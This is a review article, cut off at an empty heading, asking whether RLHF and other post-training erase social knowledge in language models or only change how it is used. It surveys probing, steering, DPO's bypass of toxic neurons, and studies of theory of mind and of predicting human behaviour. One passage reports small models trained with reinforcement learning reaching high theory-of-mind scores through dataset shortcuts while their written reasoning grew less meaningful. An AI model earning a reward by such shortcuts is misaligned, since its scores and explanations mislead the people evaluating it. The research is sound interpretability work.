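# Does RLHF Erase Social Knowledge in Language Models or Change How It Is Used?

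## What does the hypothesis claim?

Large language models learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing, much of it about what people believe and feel, why they act, and how they see the groups around them. Developers then train the models further, in large part on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and this changes what the models write about people. The hypothesis is that social knowledge stays in the model, held in patterns of activity across many of its units, and that the later training changes how the model uses those patterns. A competing account is that the later training erases some of what the model had learned.

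The two accounts are hard to tell apart from a model's output because both can produce the same text. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave Google's open model Gemma 4 12B a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and had the model complete a sentence about why he acted as he did. When he reported them, the model's completions cited duty and concern for others. Across all versions of the story, at most 1% of completions mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with 8.5 to 16.3% of human answers. The model may have inferred no spite (absence), or it may have inferred spite and left it out (suppression).

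Social cognition includes inferring motives and tracking beliefs, such as knowing that Anna will look for her keys in the drawer where she left them, even though her brother has moved them. Psychologists call the general ability to infer mental states and predict behaviour from them theory of mind. This differs from mind attribution, which is the readiness to say that an octopus or a chatbot has a mind at all. Social cognition also includes recognising emotions and knowing about social groups, including the stereotypes that other people hold about them. Developers have plenty of reason to discourage stereotypes and claims of machine consciousness, but little reason to train away the ability to work out who knows what, so the hypothesis could hold for some of these abilities and fail for others.

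### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token has a running activation called the residual stream. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, each layer reads the stream and adds to it the output of its attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Because layers add to the stream, information written early can still be there at the end, whether or not any later layer uses it.

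Suppose an activation had only three numbers. At the last word of "He reported her to get even", the activation is (4, 1, 3). At the last word of "He reported her because the rules required it", it is (4, −2, 0). The first number is 4 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell the spiteful sentence from the dutiful one. Multiplying the three numbers by the weights 2, 1 and 2 and adding the results gives a score of 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 for the spiteful sentence and 8 − 2 + 0 = 6 for the dutiful one. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such weights from many labelled examples. The weights (2, 1, 2) form a direction, and the score measures how strongly the activation expresses it.

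Steering adds the same direction to the model's activations while it runs. Adding (2, 1, 2) to the dutiful activation gives (6, −1, 2), which also scores 15. If the model's answer then changes to spite, its output depends on that direction. If the answer doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the model contains but does not use, at least at that layer and for that question. When the answer leaves out spite, a high spite score would suggest suppression and a low score would suggest absence, provided that the probe really measures spite.

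Real activations are much longer. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers per token. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found a direction in it that separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues explain that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. This is called superposition, and it means one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

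Models don't represent every concept as a direction, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which several models arrange the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. The survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. The information was in the activations, but the first probes looked for the wrong concept, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The word "linear" can also cause confusion because it covers three properties, which *Belief Dynamics Reveal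 the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists separately: a simple probe can read the concept, a direction can steer it, and the activation is a sum of such directions.

### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model learns to predict the next token, and the result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model and a post-trained model both have a fact but use it differently. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with text about senators, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained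 model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Developers train the model on questions paired with good answers until it reliably responds as an assistant would.

RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts from that fine-tuned model. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the standard formulation the probability that people prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores: equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to maximise

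$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the reference model}.$$

The second term, the KL anchor, penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that RLHF started from. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the RLHF objective, in which the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

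$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where the first factor is the reference model's probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward. Turning this around expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. Developers can therefore train directly on pairs of answers, raising the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

Suppose the reference model is four times as likely to explain a report by duty as by spite, and people's preferences put the duty answer two points ahead. With β = 1, the formula raises that ratio from 4 to about 30, so the trained model rarely explains the report by spite. But the formula contains only output probabilities, and many different arrangements of activations could produce the new ratio, only some of which would still represent the spite. We therefore cannot tell from the training objective alone whether the knowledge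 survives.

The term "RLHF" is also used loosely. Lambert notes that in everyday use it covers several overlapping approaches, and he lists Llama 3 among the models trained with it. Several key studies of how training affects knowledge examine Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), however, reports that Meta post-trained this model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of several candidate answers for further fine-tuning. Meta preferred these methods to more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, which it considered less stable and harder to scale. Tam points out that no stage of Llama 3.1's post-training used reinforcement learning. Comparing its base and post-trained versions therefore measures the combined effect of all its post-training. DPO shares its objective with RLHF in the strict sense, so it is reasonable to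 expect similar effects from RLHF, but they are not guaranteed.

### Where the idea came from

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed a broad version of the idea called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 examples, 750 from web forums and how-to sites and 250 written by hand or taken from an existing task collection. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%.

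So a little training can bring out a great deal of ability. But LIMA had no preference training, and only its answers were evaluated, so the experiment cannot show that preference training leaves knowledge intact. The hypothesis has also become a poor description of post-training in general. Lambert objects that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests, which is far from superficial.

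Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace part of the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge". They replace such words with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. On this view, a model can have an ability that is hard to reach until post-training makes it easier. In principle, post-training could also lengthen the program needed to draw out some social knowledge.

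In the more specific precursor to the hypothesis, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked inside GPT2-medium, a small OpenAI model, to study toxic language. They trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and used its direction to find units in the feed-forward blocks that push the output towards toxic words. Each of these units becomes active when the residual stream points in a certain direction, and then adds its own vector to the stream. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer cut an automated toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, which confirmed that the direction affects how toxic the output is.

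Lee and colleagues next applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and the toxicity score fell to 0.208. DPO barely changed the toxic vectors or any other weight in the model. But tiny adjustments across many layers added up to an offset that steered the residual stream away from the region where the toxic units become active. When the researchers enlarged that region by strengthening a few of the weights that trigger the units, the toxicity came back, so DPO had bypassed the ability without removing it.

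Later work corrected the details. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that the toxic neurons account for only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. Most of the effect came from small activation shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. That leaves the bypass in place and makes it more distributed than Lee and colleagues had thought. It is still a long way from toxic words in GPT-2 to beliefs and motives in a modern assistant. (Lee and colleagues also call DPO an RLHF algorithm, which is the loose usage again.)

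### Three claims that can fail separately

The hypothesis about social knowledge bundles together three claims.

- **Social knowledge is distributed.** Many units, heads or layers carry it jointly, and none is sufficient alone. The claim fails if one neuron or attention head turns out to do the work.
- **It survives post-training.** What the base model represented in a given situation, the post-trained model still represents in that situation. The claim fails if a sound test finds the information in the base model and no longer finds it afterwards.
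- **Post-training changes its use.** The same information now has a different effect on the output. The claim fails if the answers changed because the representation itself changed, or if the model uses the information just as before.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Training can erase a distributed pattern or leave a single neuron unchanged, so showing that belief tracking is distributed does not show that it survives. Even if it survives, it might shape answers exactly as it did in the base model, and there would be no change in its use to explain.

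In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." While the model processed a false statement, they replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a matching true statement, and recorded where the swap moved the model's verdict towards "true". The resulting maps for the two versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The direction in the activations that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same after post-training, while the direction for refusing harmful requests changed more.

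Du and colleagues also found that activations from the base model nearly always worked when transplanted into the post-trained model, but the reverse transplant often failed. This suggests that post-training had added new representations alongside the old ones. None of this work concerned social knowledge. Raters may well penalize a model for voicing a stereotype or accusing a colleague of spite, but not for knowing where Seattle is, so the survival of facts about cities is only weak evidence that social knowledge survives as well.

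## How does social behaviour differ before and after post-training?

In most experiments, post-training makes language models worse at predicting what people do, but it usually raises their scores on tests of what a character in a story believes. Any explanation of what happens to social knowledge has to account for both results.

### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured the first effect with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript records in plain text what a participant read and how they responded. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word such as "bloodshed" existed in English and another if it didn't. One participant rejected "seaplane", and a model has to allow for such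 mistakes to predict people well.

The researchers gave each model the transcripts and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the participants made. The score for a response, called the negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so lower scores mean better predictions.

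Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every direct comparison. The average effect size was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, and 0.14 for reasoning models, which they train to reach correct answers step by step. An effect size of 1 would mean a difference of one standard deviation. The effects were small but appeared in every domain of experiment. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got better at predicting people with each generation.

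Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models gave people's choices lower likelihoods and predicted them less accurately than the same models did before post-training. Overconfidence alone could explain the lower likelihoods but not the lower accuracy. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61, while a model that gives A 99% has an average of 1.39, which is worse. But both models rank A first, so both guess right 70% of the time. Since accuracy fell, some of the post-trained models' first choices must have moved away from what people choose.

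They suggest that base models capture human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites them. Overwriting would be erasure, but the data are all model outputs, which fit a change in use equally well. Further training also does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from the predecessor of Psych-201, predicted people better even on new tasks, with an effect size of 0.28.

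### Games with and without a history

Some of these experiments, like the one with words, have little to do with other people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, chose a more social setting, in which each decision depends on an opponent. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by human players. Some players bargained over a sum of money that lost value every round, and others haggled over the price of a good. In a persuasion game, players spent 20 rounds deciding whether to buy from a seller who profited from every sale and could lie about quality. The rest played ten rounds of a game with two options, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. (The opponents were in fact language models, which the players did not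 know for certain.)

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probabilities of answers such as "accept" and "reject". They checked whether the base model's or the post-trained model's probabilities correlated better with the players' choices. The base model won 213 of 235 valid comparisons, or nearly ten to one. The prompt format doesn't explain this, because the base model still won five to one when both models received plain text, and it did about as well when both received the chat format that suits the post-trained model.

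But the advantage disappears when there is no history to take into account:

| Setting | Base model predicts better | Post-trained model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Two-option games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
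| Two-option games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries, no opponent | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difference between how people should act and how they do act. When people play a game only once, their choices correlate at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with that equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. A shift towards textbook answers therefore helps models predict people's choices in one-round games. Over several rounds, players start to retaliate against opponents who cheat them and reward those who treat them well, and the same shift then makes the predictions worse.

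The models predicted one-off choices better after post-training, so a general loss of knowledge about people can't explain the reversal. Such a loss would have made their predictions worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge is preserved and that post-training changes only which patterns of behaviour the model expresses, so the model could still predict a grudge but no longer does. This doesn't follow from the reversal, because training could have erased what the model had learned about grudges and bluffing in particular without affecting its knowledge of game theory.

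### Tests of what a character believes

Theory-of-mind tests have correct answers, so a shift towards correct answers should raise the scores. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared four base models and seven instruction-tuned models with 73 children aged 7 to 10, using stories about false beliefs, white lies and nested intentions. Averaged over the tests, no base model reached the children's level, while some of the larger instruction-tuned models exceeded it. The researchers suggested that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication, which depends on taking the other person's perspective. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports a similar divide for beliefs about beliefs. GPT-4 and Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned Google model, performed at or slightly below the level of adults, while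 models without fine-tuning had little or no success.

However, most of the instruction-tuned models that van Duijn and colleagues tested had no base counterpart in the study. GPT-4 differs from an older base model such as BLOOM in many ways besides post-training. Three of the four base models also beat the children on the simplest false-belief story, and the researchers say that base models may know more than the test format reveals.

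*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, testing 17 open models on 192 variants of 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. In half of the variants the first character sees the move, so a model can't succeed by always naming the original location. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the two locations as the next word, a method that suits base models because it doesn't require them to answer a question. Instruction-tuned models had about 1.4 times the base models' odds of being correct, and reasoning models about 2.1 times.

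These averages combine stories that ended with a sentence like "John thinks the book is in the" and stories that ended with one like "John goes to get the book from the". The word "thinks" made the models more likely to name the original location, even when John had watched the move. The effect was already present at the end of pretraining in Olmo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The table shows how often two Olmo 2 base models named the original location. A perfect model would name it in every story where the character missed the move and in none of the others.

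| Base model and wording | Character missed the move | Character saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 13B, "thinks" | 94% | 81% |
| Olmo 2 13B, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% |
| Olmo 2 32B, "thinks" | 98% | 65% |
| Olmo 2 32B, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% |

The 13B model separates knowledge from ignorance better with "goes to get" than with "thinks", even though its false-belief score is lower. With "thinks", it scores 94% on false beliefs but gives the same answer in 81% of the stories where the character knows the truth, a gap of 13 points. With "goes to get", it scores only 54% on false beliefs, but the gap is 44 points. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that "thinks" biases people in the same direction. A likely reason is that speakers tend to choose "thinks" over "knows" when they believe someone is wrong.

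Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed Olmo 2 from early pretraining to the finished assistant to see what each training stage adds. The 13B model became sensitive to false beliefs late in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO then left its scores with the "thinks" wording almost unchanged but markedly improved its false-belief score with the other wording. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training had little effect on this model's scores when the character saw the move. The model therefore seems to have become better at distinguishing characters who saw the move from those who didn't, not just more likely to assume ignorance. Post-training appears to have brought out an ability the base model already had.

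In the 32B model, post-training clearly lowered the scores for characters who saw the move. Across the 17 models, reasoning training strengthened the effect of "thinks", whereas instruction tuning had weakened it. Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13B base model about the character who moved the object, who can't be wrong about where it is. The model still leaned towards the original location when the *other* character had missed the move, so it doesn't keep the two characters' beliefs fully separate.

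### Asking the same thing in another way

If one word can change the score this much, a wrong answer may have more to do with the question than with what the model can infer. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 had matched or beaten people on their tests of false beliefs, irony and hints, but it did much worse than people at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it typically replied that the story didn't make this clear, when the expected answer was no.

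Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might fail to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate several possibilities without ranking them, or it might rank the right one as most likely without committing to it. They then asked GPT-4 whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not known, and it answered correctly for every story.

Both questions require the same inference from the story, but only the original requires the model to assert something the story never states. If GPT-4 had been unable to make the inference, it should have failed both. Researchers can therefore run a behavioural test for suppression by rewording a question so that it requires the same knowledge but removes a reason for withholding it, then checking whether the model answers correctly.

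A model could also get full marks on the new question by always assuming ignorance, since "didn't know" was always the correct answer. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark implied that the speaker didn't know, did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, and in the neutral version it was unsure 42 times out of 90. Llama 2 70B had outscored people on the original test, but its answers were no different when the remark implied knowledge than when it implied nothing, so its high score probably came from a bias towards assuming ignorance.

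Even with this control, the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had inferred Lisa's ignorance while answering the original question. It may have made the inference only when the second question called for a comparison. Strachan and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that GPT models can compute such inferences but don't do so spontaneously. In that case, GPT-4 had no inference to suppress when it first answered. They plausibly attribute its caution to OpenAI's training against fabricated answers, but they had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison.

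The original failure may also have been specific to that model version or that form of the test. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4 scored notably higher on a faux pas test than the 60% it scored in Strachan and colleagues' study. But its test had six scoring questions per story instead of four, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Rewording the prompt helps models with ordinary facts as well. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small open model, on 25 facts. For each fact, the researchers put one contradicting falsehood into five wordings, and every prompt left room for the model to correct it. The model made 18 errors when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, but only one to four with each of the other four wordings. Most of the 18 errors therefore can't come from missing facts.

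The same kind of test gives less support to the view that the knowledge survives when it is applied to the strategic games. In one variant, Shapira and colleagues explicitly asked the models to predict what a human would do, and the base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons. Asking the models to be selfish or emotional didn't overturn the result either. If the post-trained models could make better predictions but didn't by default, we would expect at least one of these prompts to help. One may have helped a little, since a count of wins doesn't show whether the losing model came closer. Some other prompt might also have worked, so these results are only weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

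### Training aimed at theory of mind

Another way to look for a hidden ability is to reward it. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering theory-of-mind questions correctly. This isn't RLHF, because it doesn't use human preferences. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on stories with up to three levels of belief, such as "Anne thinks that Ben thinks that Carl thinks". On questions with four levels, the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters rose from 24% to 86%. But in models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, the written reasoning became much shorter and less meaningful as scores rose. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, which led Lu and colleagues to suspect that models can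 solve these benchmarks without step-by-step reasoning about minds.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found a similar pattern in a 7B model. After training on questions with one to three levels of belief, it scored 73% on one-level questions and 94% on four-level questions, the opposite of what we would expect if it were reasoning about nested beliefs. None of the gain carried over to OpenToM, a benchmark excluded from training, where the trained models scored between 57% and 62% and the untrained model scored 59%.

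Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely reason. Hi-ToM, the benchmark with the four-level questions, has a nearly perfect shortcut. To answer "Where does Anne think Ben thinks the beans are?", a model only needs to find where the beans were when Anne left the scene, and can ignore Ben. This rule gives the right answer to 99% of the questions with three or four levels. Four of the eight datasets they examined had shortcuts, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on one of the four, its score on that dataset rose from 62% to about 95%, while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%.

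On datasets without shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by about 6 points, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar kinds of story. So reinforcement learning can improve theory of mind when the data leave no easier way to earn the reward. It is much harder to tell whether the training brings out an ability the model already had or builds a new one, because both would raise the score.

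### Why answers cannot locate the change

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that much of the dispute about theory of mind in language models comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it computes them in the same way. A program that looks up products in a table can match a person who multiplies, but only on products in the table. A model can therefore answer correctly without reasoning as people do, as with the shortcut in Hi-ToM. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, such as a story that is too long or an unfamiliar word.

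Comparing a base model's answers with those of its post-trained version can't by itself show whether a new error comes from lost social knowledge or from a failure to use it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model, answers false-belief questions. One group of attention heads in the middle layers tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These heads don't seem to be specific to minds, and an out-of-date photograph poses the same kind of problem as an out-of-date belief. A separate group in later layers retrieves the word for the answer. If further training disrupted the first group, the model would lose track of the false belief. If it disrupted only the second, the model would still represent the mismatch but fail to use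 it. In both cases, the model could give the same wrong answer about where someone will look for their keys.

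## How do language models represent what other people believe?

In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a story about a boy named Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. They then asked the children where Maxi would look for his chocolate when he came home.

To answer "blue", a reader has to track where Maxi thinks the chocolate is (the blue cupboard) separately from where it is (the green one), because the next question may be about its real location. The reader also has to notice that Maxi missed the move, because the answer would be "green" if he had watched it through the window. So a language model's activations have to differ between the two versions of the story, and that difference has to affect the answer. According to the hypothesis, a distributed pattern carries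 this difference.

### Reading a belief from activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this difference with linear probes. They used stories from a test called BigToM. In one of them, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't see. After each story came a statement about what the pitcher contained. Every statement had two labels: whether it was true in the world, and whether it was true according to the character. For Maxi, the labels would be:

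| | "The chocolate is in the green cupboard" | "The chocolate is in the blue cupboard" |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi missed the move | World: true. Maxi: false. | World: false. Maxi: true. |
| Maxi saw the move | World: true. Maxi: true. | World: false. Maxi: false. |

The researchers gave the stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, and trained separate probes on the output of each attention head at the last token. In all but the earliest layers, probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the world. Probes on most heads could not predict whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy. For some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief reasonably well.

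The table shows why the character's view is harder to read. Suppose an activation contained only two separate facts, whether the statement is true in the world and whether the character saw the change. The character believes the statement if it is true and they saw the change, or if it is false and they did not. A weighted sum of the two facts can sort at most three of these four cases correctly, or 75% if the cases are equally common. Accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that the model had already combined the facts into something like "this is what Noor thinks".

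Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the experiment on 12 models, this time probing the residual stream. Even in a model with 70 million parameters, probes predicted whether the statement was true in the world with 95% accuracy. They predicted the character's view with about 80% accuracy in Llama-2-13B, but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, an open research model of similar size trained on about a seventh as much text. Pythia may contain the two separate facts without having combined them.

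Bortoletto and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, so this comparison includes the reinforcement learning that Llama 3.1 lacked. Post-training raised the probes' accuracy on the character's view by up to 29 points in the 7B model and made little difference in the 70B model. It did not make the belief markedly harder to read at any of the three sizes, which is direct evidence against erasure, at least in these stories. RLHF may not have caused the gain, since probe accuracy on a Pythia model rose by up to 26 points after supervised fine-tuning alone. Because the researchers trained a new probe for each model, the result shows that the information is present before and after post-training, but not that it keeps the same form.

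The 70B model's answers changed much more than its probe results. The base version answered both the seen and the unseen version of a story correctly 78% of the time, compared with 56% for the chat version. Probes could read the beliefs equally well in both models, as we would expect if post-training made the answers worse by changing how the model uses the information. But the 13B model's answers improved after post-training, from 35% to 47%, so post-training doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers scored answers by their probability, which may have lowered the 70B chat model's score.

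A probe with thousands of weights might find patterns in anything, so the researchers ran two control tests. When they shuffled the labels at random, the probes' accuracy fell to chance, so the probes weren't just memorising examples. The probes also kept most of their accuracy when they were given only a few principal components, the combinations of units that vary most across the stories. Neither test shows that the information is about minds, because a model with no concept of belief could pass both by combining the words "does not see" with the statement.

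The character's view was also fragile. Accuracy fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement, and it fell in every model when they added an unrelated statement from another story. Even specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story, which they had expected to help, didn't. Accuracy improved only when the story spelled out what the character believed at first. The same changes hardly affected probes for the state of the world. If ten meaningless tokens can make a belief harder to read, a drop in probe accuracy after training is weak evidence that the training erased it. (Probes have more general faults too, which a later section takes up.)

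### Steering the answer

A belief that probes can read from a model's activations may have no effect on what the model writes. Zhu and colleagues tested for an effect by adding the probes' directions to the attention heads of Mistral-7B while it answered questions about what characters believed. The last column of the table shows how many stories the model answered correctly both when the character saw the change and when the character missed it.

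| Direction added | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in the world" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in the world" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Only the direction for a conflict between the character's view and the world worked. The direction for the character's view alone had no effect, even though a probe could decode that view from some attention heads.

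This direction pushes the model towards the outdated answer, since accuracy fell when the character had seen the change. But the intervention is the same for every story, so it gives the model no information about which characters saw the change. The rise from 31% to 58% in the last column must therefore depend on a difference that the model itself drew from the stories. Before steering, a strong preference for the true state of the world had hidden much of that difference.

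Bortoletto and colleagues got larger gains without probes. They averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect belief statements, and added this average to the residual stream. Llama-2-13B-chat's score for getting both versions right rose from 47% to 91%. The same addition raised its score from 31% to 87% on a harder task, inferring a character's belief from what the character does. Llama-2-70B-chat, which had done worse than its base model, rose from 56% to 89% on the original task. The intervention seems to have uncovered suppressed knowledge, but as with GPT-4 and the faux pas stories, it may instead have caused the model to make an inference that it wouldn't otherwise have made.

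It is also unclear whether the added pattern represents another person's perspective. In a control test, the researchers replaced the key event with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the latte. Steering improved every model's score on this test too. The researchers concluded that steering does not harm other abilities, but the result also suggests that part of the pattern favours correct answers in general. Tests that use only false beliefs are even harder to interpret. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) used steering to raise Gemma-3-4B's accuracy on false-belief stories from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Steering that only made the model favour the outdated answer could have produced the same gain.

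### Across units

None of this yet shows that the pattern is distributed. "Distributed" could mean that the pattern involves many units within an activation, many attention heads, or several layers, or that the model uses the same mechanisms for tasks unrelated to people. Each could be true without the others.

A pattern can involve thousands of units and still be a single direction, because a direction assigns a weight to every unit. Suppose that each of 4,096 units is higher, on average, by a tenth of a standard deviation in the version of the story where Maxi missed the move. Guessing the version from one unit would be right only 52% of the time. If the units' random variation is independent, guessing from the sum of all 4,096 would be right 99.9% of the time, even with 1% of the units set to zero. The principal components that Bortoletto and colleagues used are also weighted sums over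 all the units. A few components were enough, so the pattern is simple, but it may still involve many units.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a method from brain imaging to look for units that specialise in reasoning about people's mental states. They gave models stories that call for such reasoning and control stories that don't, such as one about out-of-date printed bus schedules. They then picked out the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units, and set those activations to zero.

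Across 20 models, setting the most selective units to zero lowered scores on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than the drop from setting the same number of the least selective units to zero, a reliable but small difference. If the models relied mainly on a small group of units for these tests, the difference should have been larger, because the least selective units barely respond to the stories. The result suggests that many units are involved, although the method could also have picked the wrong ones.

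### A few critical weights

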